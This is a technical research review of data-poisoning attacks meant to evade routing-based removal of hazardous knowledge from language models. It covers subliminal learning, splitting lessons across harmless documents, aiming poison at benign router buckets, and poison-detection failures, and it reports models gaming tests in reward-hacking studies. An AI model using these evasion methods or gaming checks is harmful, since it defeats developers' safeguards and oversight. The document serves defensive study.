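The oldest evidence that appearance and training effect can come apart is from image classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made pictures that a person would label correctly as dogs but that a network represented internally almost as if they were a particular picture of a fish. They called this a feature collision. To produce one, the attacker looks for a picture x that minimises

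‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where t is the target (the fish), b is an ordinary picture of a dog, f gives the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and β controls how much x must look like b. Training on x with the label "dog" teaches the network to call that region of its feature space "dog", and the unaltered fish picture lies in the same region.

Shafahi and colleagues first retrained only the last layer of an already trained network to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned picture among about 1,800 clean ones made the network misclassify the chosen target picture in all 1,099 trials, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average. The attack worked every time partly because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit every one of them.

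When training adjusted all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers changed until the network represented the poison like any other picture of its class. The attack needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target, to succeed roughly 60% of the time.

A routed language model combines both situations. The router's encoder stays frozen, so a text that collides with a benign one there will keep colliding with it throughout training. The language model adjusts all its layers and can learn to distinguish texts that the encoder confuses. Such learning ruined the single-picture attack, which depended on the network confusing two pictures. It wouldn't hinder an evader in the same way, because the evader wants the language model to process the text correctly even though the encoder misplaces it.

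Later attacks on image classifiers did not need collisions. *MetaPoison* (2020) had a 100% success rate with about 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000 when the victim fine-tuned an existing network. In the same year, Geiping, Fowl and other researchers introduced gradient matching. As in PADHASH, the attack on hash functions described earlier, the attacker alters correctly labelled pictures until their gradient points the same way as one that would teach the network to misclassify the target. This makes the dot product in the first-order formula large, while the pictures still look ordinary.

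In 2021, Wallace, Zhao, Feng and Singh applied concealed poisoning to text. Fifty added examples made a sentiment classifier frequently rate texts that mentioned James Bond as positive, although none of the fifty contained the name. A similar attack made a language model write negatively about the iPhone. These experiments are several years old, and the models were small by current standards. Each experiment also taught the network very little, because it only linked a picture or phrase to a label or attitude that the network already had.

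More recently, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested how much of an arbitrary update an attacker can reproduce with data. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, they started with gradients designed to ruin an image classifier and searched for images whose gradients came close to them. Their attacker knew the network's weights at every step and could add new poisoned images to every batch. With plain gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the data wrecked three out of four training runs.

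With Adam, the same method only slowed training. Even when a fifth of the data was poison, the best accuracy fell only from 67% to 62%, though reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of four. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the pictures it could use, first to valid images and then to images close to real ones. An evader is tightly restricted too, because each example must be readable prose that falls in a benign bucket. Such examples could probably reproduce only part of the update that a hazardous manual would cause. Teaching a network a subject also requires many specific changes, not just the strong push in a bad direction that would ruin it.

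### Preferences that travel in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and other researchers described in 2025, a model learns something that has no visible connection to its training data. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

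*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a first-order explanation. Let θ_0 be the parameters that both models started from, and let the biased teacher be at θ_0 + ε·Δ, where Δ is a direction of length 1. If training on the numbers moves the student by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε · ⟨δ, Δ⟩

A small step with a positive dot product therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, whatever the training data is about. Because the two models started out identical, imitating the teacher's numbers partly reproduces the change that made the teacher different.

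This explanation depends on a shared starting point, and the original study found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even without a shared starting point. They used small open models with known training histories, and counted a run as transfer if the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any model in a control group. The last row of the table pairs Pythia and OLMo models, and the other rows use Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

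| What teacher and student have in common | Runs that showed transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All these results are well above chance, but the effect is far weaker between models that started from different weights. An outsider attacking a model trained from scratch would get only this weaker effect, because the developer draws the initial weights at random and has no reason to publish them. If the developer instead continues training a public model, the attacker can start from the same weights.

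Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights, and it was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It also depended heavily on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 98% of its answers when the instructions matched those from training, but in only 1% when they gave the model a different name. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. The two groups used models of different sizes and types, so both results may be correct.

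Lists of numbers would be an excellent carrier for an evader, because any encoder would place them near other lists of numbers, far from anything hazardous. Ordinary prose can also work. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the term "covert influence" for any bias that a model acquires from data that shows little trace of it to either a human reader or a language model. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered natural text. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), misalignment can also pass from teacher to student, so the effect is not limited to harmless preferences.

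### Broad changes from narrow data

A model can also draw a much broader conclusion from narrow data than the data's content suggests. In December 2025, Betley and other researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that had gone out of use since the 1830s made it answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the effect was much weaker in models with public weights. They themselves found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data.

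Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search and found 6,575, which they report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers, and together they cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or speaking like someone from the nineteenth century. One search method evolves short descriptions of datasets, and another trains a language model to rewrite ordinary examples. The search rewards data that induces the behaviour. Language models also judge whether the data looks like normal training material and whether a reader could guess its effect.

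Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to predict what 64 of these datasets would do. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset did induce, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The search used a single model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also had the intended effect on all five other models tested, including some from another family. An attacker could therefore prepare such data without access to the victim's initial weights, which makes it more worrying than subliminal learning from number lists.

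These results warrant some caution. The behaviours often became only modestly more common, and some datasets failed to reproduce their effect in a second training run. Of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% worked on all five models, compared with 84% of the most predictable ones. All the experiments involved fine-tuning finished models on small datasets. During pretraining, a few hundred examples would be a tiny part of the corpus, and later training might undo their effect.

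*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also reports that, across model families and sizes, broad changes in behaviour increase as a model learns the narrow data better. A developer therefore can't easily prevent these changes by adjusting the training settings without also preventing the model from learning the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

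### Dispositions and knowledge

All the traits in the experiments with number lists, bird names and surprising datasets are dispositions, or tendencies in how a model uses knowledge it already has. A model whose outputs express a love of cats had already learned about cats, and GPT-4.1's earlier training data presumably included plenty of nineteenth-century prose. Selecting a disposition takes very little information, such as four bits to pick one favourite out of 16 animals. An evader's poison, however, has to supply the knowledge itself.

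The best argument against evasion rests on this difference. A model cannot learn technical details unless something in its training data depends on them, so the poisoned text must contain tokens that carry those details. A good encoder responds to the same tokens, so the more of them a text contains, the closer its embedding moves to the hazardous bucket. The attacker must therefore choose between teaching the details and having the text routed as benign.

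Subliminal learning does not clearly refute the claim that details need tokens that visibly carry them. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers could encode about a million bits, enough for some 20,000 words of plain text, but training does not decode messages. It passes on only those differences between teacher and student that imitation happens to reproduce, and the known cases seem to involve very simple differences. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA add-on could recover most of the effect, except with larger add-ons. *Subliminal Steering* describes related work in which the teacher's bias is also roughly one direction in the model's internal activity.

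Teaching a model a body of technical knowledge would presumably require many separate, fairly precise changes. The distance formula does not rule out transferring such knowledge, because Δ can stand for anything the teacher has learned, including facts. An attacker who has the victim's initial weights might therefore be able to pass on some knowledge through unrelated text. Without those weights, the attacker would have to rely on effects like those in the lower rows of the table, which raised a simple preference by one or two percentage points.

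The claim that these tokens pull the embedding towards the hazardous bucket is easier to attack. How far a document's embedding moves depends mainly on the share of the text that carries the lesson, whereas how much a model learns depends mainly on the total amount. If D documents of n tokens each devote a share s to the lesson, the model sees

N = D · n · s

tokens of it. Halving s and doubling D leaves N unchanged but moves every document closer to the benign centre. A lesson of a million tokens would fill half of 2,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, or a tenth of 10,000 such documents. In the toy model, a document that is one-tenth Spanish has the embedding (0.82, 0.18), well inside the benign bucket. Training programs usually average the loss over the tokens in a batch, so each token of the lesson counts for as much in a long harmless document as in a short hazardous one.

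Dilution therefore weakens the argument when a router embeds whole documents. Routing by passage restores much of the argument's force, because the attacker can then dilute the lesson only if it still makes sense in fragments shorter than a passage. Dilution may also make the lesson less effective. A model trained on a fact only through stories about lost dogs may not produce it when asked directly. Nobody knows how large this loss would be, but Nief and colleagues found a sensitivity to instructions that suggests it could matter.

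### Text that serves two purposes

Some texts belong in a benign bucket but still teach part of a hazardous subject. If Spanish is the knowledge to remove and Italian is not, a router should send an Italian novel to the retained parameters. Training on the novel will also improve the model's Spanish, because the languages share much of their grammar and many word roots. The product of g_T with the gradient of the Italian text is therefore positive, even though the encoder correctly places the novel among other Italian texts.

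This counts as evasion only if the poisoned model learns more Spanish than a model trained on the same benign data without the poison, because a developer who keeps Italian has accepted whatever Spanish a model can learn from it. The extra knowledge consists of what distinguishes Spanish from Italian, and a model can learn those differences only from text that shows them. The argument about tokens therefore applies to these differences, but not to what the two languages share.

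How much the shared part matters varies by subject. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives a rough estimate for biology. Once they had removed biology articles from the training data, also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science barely changed how well a model predicted biology text, so by this measure those articles had taught it little biology. But nobody wrote those articles to teach biology as well as their own subjects, and the average loss over many articles could hide a few details that matter a great deal to someone planning harm.

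An attacker may also need to add only a few facts if a legitimate field already contains nearly everything a hazardous project requires. The poisoned data can then contain so little hazardous content that it gets past a router that works well on individual passages. The developer could mark the whole neighbouring field as hazardous, but would then lose the useful knowledge in it.

### Knowledge divided among many harmless documents

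An attacker could also divide the lesson so that no document contains enough of it to be hazardous. Suppose each of 5,000 English stories uses one Spanish word in a context that makes its meaning clear. One word is 0.5% of a 200-token story, and in the toy model it moves the embedding only from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.896, 0.104). Routing by passage would not help, because no passage contains more than one foreign word.

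Such stories could teach a model many Spanish words, even if each word had to appear in many stories. They could not teach it to conjugate verbs or order the words in a sentence, because those patterns appear only where several Spanish words stand together. Longer stretches of Spanish would show the patterns, but an encoder would recognise them most easily. Splitting therefore suits knowledge made up of separate items but works badly when the knowledge lies in how the items relate, as in a long procedure where each step depends on the one before.

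A capable model may infer some of those relations itself. With Spanish vocabulary from the stories and grammar from Italian, it could probably write many correct sentences. Ghosal and colleagues saw a mild form of such inference in their Wikipedia model, which could still answer some questions about an article after they had retrained it without that article. More capable models should be able to infer more of the missing relations, so an attacker would need to state fewer of them.

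If the pieces are small enough, better embeddings won't help, because the router already classifies each document correctly. Even a perfect reader, judging the 5,000 stories one at a time, would call each of them an English story. Only the collection is hazardous, so any method that judges documents individually, including conventional data filtering, will miss the hazard.

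## Whether the lesson of a misrouted example stays in the model

The last condition for evasion is that the lesson must be stored in the parameters that the developer keeps. Several routing designs keep the removable parameters active on unlabeled text, so much of what the model learns from that text may end up in them even though no mask sends it there. This effect, called absorption, is the main reason to think that a router could make mistakes and still protect the model.

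### How absorption works

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing kept working when many labels were missing. Their account has three steps.

1. Routing the labelled hazardous texts creates features in the removable parameters, meaning units that respond to a particular kind of content. These features are useful for more than the labelled texts.
2. When the model processes a related text without a label, the same features take part in the prediction and reduce its error.
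3. Training changes parameters in response to error, so little remains to make the retained parameters learn the features again.

The toy model used earlier for co-adaptation shows the effect in numbers. Its output is the sum of a retained part r and a removable part m. Suppose the right output for a Spanish phrase is 1, and labelled Spanish stories have raised m to 0.9 and left r at 0. The error on an unlabelled Spanish story is then 0.1 instead of 1. If both parts learn at the same rate, they share the correction equally, and r ends at 0.05. Without the labelled stories, both parts would have started at 0, and r would have ended at 0.5. After ablation, the model keeps 5% of the right output if it was trained on the labelled stories and 50% if it wasn't.

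Ward and colleagues identify two separate effects. The removable parameters make the whole correction smaller, an effect called inoculation, and they take a share of the correction that is left, which is absorption in the paper's narrower sense. Both effects require the removable parameters to take part in the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues found signs that the features are broader than the labels. In a model with 303 million parameters, they confined what the model learned from predicting the token "California" to one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, that number was also closely associated with the tokens for Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, which they had never routed. Increasing it made the model write about California.

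DEMix, an older design, gives each layer one block for hazardous text and another for everything else, and uses only one of them for each prediction. In the same study, Cloud and colleagues trained DEMix on their children's stories, with woodland stories as the hazardous material. Whenever some woodland stories lacked labels, deleting the hazardous block made the model better at predicting woodland stories. The unlabelled ones had trained the other block while the removable block was absent, and the other block had also seen far more text overall.

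Under the same conditions, gradient routing removed more than filtering did whenever any labels were missing, and the advantage persisted after retraining on 64 woodland stories. It also made the model worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

### How much leaks into the retained parameters

The most useful measurement comes from Shilov and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish stories. They withheld the labels of a fifth of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, and put those stories in SGTM's unlabelled stream. After ablation, they measured the model's loss on Spanish. They then trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. An ordinary model needed about 965,000 Spanish tokens to reach the same loss as the ablated model.

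leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a text that the filter misses trains the whole model in the usual way.

In this 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also tried models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and the larger models consistently leaked less, even though the removable part was the same size in each. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, all tiny by current standards.

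The 0.7% may be too high or too low. It may be too high because all Spanish text in this experiment, labelled or not, updated the table that turns each token into numbers. Ablation leaves that table in place, so some of the Spanish that survived probably came from labelled stories. The figure may be too low because ablation can leave a model that gives Spanish tokens absurdly low probabilities, which raises its loss and makes it look worse at Spanish than it is. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere in the study by adjusting the model's overall tendency to produce each token, but they left the correction out when they measured leakage, to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

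Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment also suggests that loss can overstate how much knowledge was removed. They compared the SGTM model with a model trained on filtered data that was equally good at general knowledge, and retrained both on biology. The SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster at first, until the two curves met. They infer that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

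To find out which parameters learn from unlabelled text, the researchers took a model trained with complete labels and computed its gradients on new stories, without masks. They divided the norm of each gradient by the norm of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the retained ones, and English stories did the opposite. The removable parameters also had far larger relative gradients on Spanish stories than on English ones. These results fit Cloud and colleagues' account.

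The retained parameters fit the absorption explanation less well, since they received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this is surprising given such low leakage, and suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Dividing by the length of the parameters also makes the updates to the removable part look larger by comparison. If the retained parameters are ten times as long, a 1% change in them is five times as large as a 2% change in the removable ones. In exploratory experiments on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation in gradient norms, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak. The leakage figures are therefore better evidence that something protects the retained parameters than that absorption does.

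### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's results point the same way, but they are compute ratios. Roland and colleagues prefer these to raw losses because a drop in loss takes much more training late in a run than early on. They record an ordinary model's loss on each subject as it trains, and fit the curve

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. For any other model, they find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss, and divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and an ablated model predicts virology as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, the ablated model's compute ratio on virology is 0.60.

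Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is grammar and general science, which it learns from other text, so such a ratio does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology.

To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after discarding half of the labels. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as general text, whereas GRAM switches on the core and all four modules for an unlabelled batch and updates them all. After ablation, GRAM's average ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. Adding small sets of extra weights to a filtered model had matched GRAM when labels were complete, but in this test it did no better than filtering alone.

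To achieve this with GRAM, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of an ordinary layer's width to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. They attribute the advantage to absorption but say nobody has yet investigated that explanation directly.

The story model gives a hint of how far absorption goes without masks. With p_as at 1, the labels only switched on the right module, and the ratio on removed topics was 0.89, about halfway between 1 for the ordinary model and 0.78 for filtering. The module's presence apparently kept a good part of the lesson out of the core, but much less than was kept out when masks sometimes protected the core.

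### Redirecting poison after training

Absorption-like effects also appear when the developer discovers the corrupted data only after training. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) applied a four-step method to image classifiers that had already trained on 1,000 corrupted pictures, of which the developer knew between 10% and 100%.

1. Add new neurons to the trained network.
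2. Apply an existing unlearning method to the original neurons, using only the corrupted pictures that the developer has found.
3. Train again on all the data. The corrupted pictures already found share one selection of the new neurons, while every other picture gets its own random selection. Unlearning continues on the original neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared selection is meant to carry the corruption, including corruption that the developer has not found. In one test, the corrupted pictures contained a trigger that made the network assign them to a particular class. When the developer had found half of these pictures, the original network followed the trigger 99% of the time before REM and about 10% afterwards, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

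Schoepf and colleagues also corrupted pictures by giving them random wrong labels or by swapping labels between two classes. Averaged over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, REM's network gave the correct label to 81% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 54% for a network retrained from scratch without the known corrupted pictures. Both networks were about 90.5% accurate on clean pictures.

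Retraining does badly because of regularity, Schoepf and colleagues' term for how much corrupted examples resemble each other. A picture with a random wrong label has little effect on how the model treats other pictures. Pictures that share a trigger all teach the same rule, so the few that the developer misses are enough to teach it again. Hazardous knowledge is regular in this sense, since a few thousand overlooked Spanish stories would teach Spanish in general.

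Regularity also helps the defender, because it makes the overlooked examples resemble the known ones, and redirection depends on that resemblance. An attacker would therefore want poisoned examples that resemble each other but not anything the developer has found. REM was not tested against such poison, because the undiscovered trigger pictures had the same trigger as the discovered ones.

### Errors that an attacker chooses

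The other results with missing labels have the same limitation, because all the tests described so far withheld labels at random. Roland and colleagues left non-random errors as an open question. These could be harder to absorb, because the labelled data might contain no examples with the property that makes the router miss an attacker's documents.

The Wikipedia experiment offers some evidence from natural errors. Each article had a single topic label, so biology in an article on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled because of the article's subject, not by chance. SGTM trained on those articles and was still worse at biology than the filtered model that had never seen them. Its removable parameters may have absorbed biology from articles on other subjects. But SGTM also lost much of its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, so imprecise removal may explain some of the effect.

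Cloud and colleagues tested a case in which a model could tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. They trained a small network to steer an agent across a grid to one of two kinds of square, only one of which was desirable. The training program could check which kind the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see beforehand which episodes those were. Ordinary rewards and penalties taught the agent to avoid bad squares when the program could check and to go to nearby bad squares when it could not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the checked episodes to separate modules for the two kinds of square, then used only the module for the desirable kind. The resulting agent sought desirable squares whether or not the program could check. With checks available for 5% of squares, it performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks.

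Ward and colleagues studied a monitor that could never detect some kinds of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing the task. In their largest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a short program and a test for it, and got full marks if the program passed the test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor recognised only the fake tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped faking tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead routed flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters and then removed those parameters, the model hardly cheated in any way.

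This result is weaker evidence about poisoning than it seems, because the other kinds of cheating never became common during training with routing. Fake tests already earned full marks, so trying other kinds of cheating could not have raised the model's score. A poisoned corpus, by contrast, contains the attacker's documents whatever the model has learned so far.

Smaller experiments come closer to testing this. In one, a model with 135 million parameters got extra reward for using any of four emphatic words, and the monitor missed one of them, "indeed". Across six such environments, some models continued throughout training to cheat in ways the monitor missed, but ablation still left less cheating than any other method. However, the missed kinds of cheating were closely related to the flagged ones. Ward and colleagues say their method fails if what the removable parameters learn from flagged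 cases does not carry over to unflagged ones.

### The stream where absorption cannot act

All of this concerns text that the model processes with its removable parameters switched on. SGTM switches them off for its benign stream, so absorption cannot protect the model there. This is an inference from SGTM's rules, and no published experiment has tested it by putting known hazardous text in that stream.

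In the toy model, a Spanish text in the benign stream again produces an error of 1, however much Spanish m has learned, and r receives the entire correction. For the benign stream, r must produce the right output alone, while for the other two streams r and m must produce it together. Only r = 1 and m = 0 satisfies both conditions. As the poison raises r, each labelled Spanish story lowers m to compensate, so the lesson gradually moves from m, which the developer will delete, into r. With a small amount of poison, real training would stop long before this move was complete.

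DEMix provides the best experimental support for this reasoning. Its unlabelled woodland stories trained one block while the hazardous block was off, and the model retained what it had learned from them after ablation.

Shilov and colleagues' fullest test of label errors never put a hazardous example in the benign stream. They varied the share of Spanish stories that the classifier missed and the share of English stories that it wrongly flagged. Missed Spanish stories always went to the unlabelled stream, and wrongly flagged English stories went to the hazardous one. The benign stream remained a tenth of the English stories, chosen with the true labels. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did under most combinations of error rates, especially when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish stories, but every missed story was in the unlabelled stream, where it had a chance of being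 absorbed.

Two other experiments let some unwanted text into the equivalent of the benign stream. For Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues filled that stream with a random tenth of the articles without the biology label, so it must have received about a tenth of any biology the labels had missed. Removal still worked well, as one would expect if the retained parameters learned fully only from that tenth.

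In the other case, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts cheated, and a fifth of those were labelled. During training, the removable parameters were off for a random 1% of the unlabelled attempts, about 44% of which cheated. With those parameters removed, the model never cheated on 99 test tasks when instructed to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on roughly 30%. This small amount of contamination evidently did no harm. But the experiment measured a tendency to cheat that the model already had before fine-tuning, and it included only one training run.

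GRAM has a similar gap in its core batches, which contain text labelled as general. In the experiments on real data, one of the four modules was also switched on for a core batch with a probability of 0.2. The virology module would therefore be on for a virology text in a core batch only 5% of the time, and the core would learn from the text without that module the other 95%. The test with missing labels did not include this situation either, because Roland and colleagues removed labels but never marked a hazardous text as general.

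The leakage figure makes it possible to compare the two streams. Suppose an attacker gets N tokens of a lesson past the router, and a share f of them lands in the benign stream. If text there teaches the retained parameters as much as it would teach an ordinary model, and text in the unlabelled stream leaks at a rate ℓ, then

effective tokens = N · [f + (1 − f) · ℓ]

The table uses a lesson of one million tokens and a leakage of 0.67%.

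| Share in the benign stream | Effective tokens from the unlabelled stream | Effective tokens from the benign stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,700 | 0 | 6,700 |
| 1% | 6,600 | 10,000 | 16,600 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
| 50% | 3,400 | 500,000 | 503,400 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 1% of the poison reaches the benign stream, that 1% affects the retained parameters more than the other 99% does. A developer who fills the benign stream with a random tenth of all unflagged text, as in the Wikipedia experiment, would multiply the attack's effect by about 16, even if the attacker hadn't tried to make the poison look especially harmless.

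The difference could decide whether an outsider can carry out the attack. To have the effect of a million tokens, the attacker would need about 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens in the benign stream, or 149,000 in the unlabelled one. Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments implies that about one document reaches the corpus for every 760 pages the attacker posts on, so the attacker would have to post on 760,000 pages in the first case and 113 million in the second. These figures are rough, since the leakage rate under random errors may not hold for deliberate ones, but even a leakage of 2% would leave a fiftyfold difference.

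Developers therefore have a reason to send text that the router classifies with low confidence to the unlabelled stream. But an attacker with a copy of the encoder can aim poisoned text at the centre of a benign bucket, where the router's confidence is highest. An attacker who has to guess is more likely to produce borderline text, so absorption probably protects best against attackers who know least about the router.

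### Poison unlike the labelled data

In the unlabelled stream, absorption depends on how the language model processes a text, not on the encoder. For example, an attacker might surround a Spanish passage with optimised tokens that move its embedding towards a benign centre. The passage is still ordinary Spanish, so the features in the removable parameters should help to predict it as well as they would any other Spanish text. Absorption should therefore work well against the crude attacks borrowed from search engines, provided that the router's confidence is low enough for it to leave the removable parameters on.

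An attacker who changes the lesson itself is harder to stop, because the removable parameters cannot already predict poison that spells Spanish in an invented way or supplies facts that no labelled text contains. The table uses the toy model to estimate how much of the lesson ends up in the retained part, depending on how much the removable part could predict beforehand. The last column assumes 31 retained units for every removable one, as with SGTM's attention heads.

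| Already predicted by the removable part | Retained, parts of equal size | Retained, 31 units to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% | 97% |

In the bottom row, the removable part starts with no advantage and learns only a share of the lesson in proportion to its size. In real networks it may learn more, because features for related material can be active even when they do not yet predict the right answer, and active units receive larger updates. The associations between California and other states are one example. But nobody has measured how leakage changes as unlabelled text becomes less like the labelled text, and an attacker would exploit that relationship.

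Disguising the lesson also has a drawback for the attacker. A model trained on Spanish only in an invented spelling may be unable to use it when someone asks a question in normal spelling. The further the poison departs from the usual way of writing about a subject, the less likely absorption is to catch it, but the less likely the model is to produce the knowledge on request.

The stories with one Spanish word each largely avoid this dilemma. Their Spanish words are spelled normally, so a model could use them later, and the removable features might well detect them. But a router would confidently place a story that is 99.5% English in the benign stream, where those features are switched off.

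## Detecting poison that the router has missed

An attacker who knows the encoder can write a hazardous document whose embedding falls in the middle of a benign bucket, where the router is most confident and absorption may not act at all. To find that document, the developer needs a second check that doesn't rely on that embedding. The developer can examine the wording, a model's internal activity as it processes the text, or how training on the text would change the model. Any such check has to find a handful of documents in an enormous corpus.

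### A few hits among a million flags

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need about eight working years to check them all.

| Poisoned documents | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
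|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1% | 225 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 250 | 0.001% | 225 | 10,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 112 |

The last row is probably closer to what it takes to teach a model a body of knowledge, so an attacker who evades the router is somewhat easier to find than one who plants a simple backdoor.

Real filters for hazardous text raise far more false alarms. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology from web text before training models on it. The first stage of their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It caught 98% of hazardous documents, and 44% of its flags were correct. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures for a classifier, but they come from a test of the term list.

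The 44% precision would be lower on ordinary data, because about 36% of the test documents were hazardous. The false positive rate works out at about 69%, on a test set with many biology papers. On 410 million ordinary web documents, the list flagged 8.4%, or about 35 million. If 250 of those documents were poison and the list caught 98% of them, one flag in 140,000 would be correct. An attacker who knew the list could also avoid its terms. A trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and, at its most lenient setting, reduced the flags to 0.94% of the corpus. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

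False flags matter less if nobody has to read the documents. A developer can drop a million documents out of a billion with almost no loss, or move them to the unlabelled stream, where absorption may act on them. But the false flags will fall mostly on subjects close to the hazardous one, such as medicine, which the developer wants the model to learn.

Counting flags by bucket can reveal an attack that individual flags cannot. If a router divides the billion documents evenly among 65,536 buckets, each holds about 15,000, and the detector wrongly flags about 15 of them. A bucket that contained all 250 poisoned documents would have about 240 flags. In practice, false flags would cluster in certain buckets, so the developer would need to know the usual number of flags in each. An attacker who fully understood the router could still avoid detection by spreading the poisoned documents over 250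 buckets, which would add about one flag to each.

### Signs in the wording

Optimised gibberish is the easiest poison to catch. A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and flags text that the model predicts unusually badly. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 would catch most of the passages described earlier that were made by replacing single tokens, but few of the more fluent imitations by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues. It would also flag some tables, lists and code.

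In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a perplexity-based defence that deletes individual words that make a text much less predictable. They poisoned a tenth of the examples in four question-answering datasets, so that a trigger made a 7-billion-parameter model add a malicious link to its answers. When the trigger was a rare word, ONION reduced the attack's success rate to 6% on one dataset but left it above 90% on the other three. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing, the attack still worked at least 92% of the time. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points. An evader who writes ordinary prose can get past such a filter without knowing about it.

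A language model can judge each document by its meaning as well as look for odd wording. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on poison with no visible connection to its effect. The poisoned examples were short answers to everyday questions, and models trained on them became fond of a particular country, religion or political figure. A judge and a simple check of word frequencies each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, but neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was barely helped.

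This result counts against filtering in general, but it concerns a disposition rather than technical knowledge. A text that teaches technical details has to contain them, so a judge who knows the hazardous subject can look for them. The attack's effect also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered for backdoors. If proportion also matters in this way in pretraining, an outsider with a few hundred documents could achieve almost nothing with this attack.

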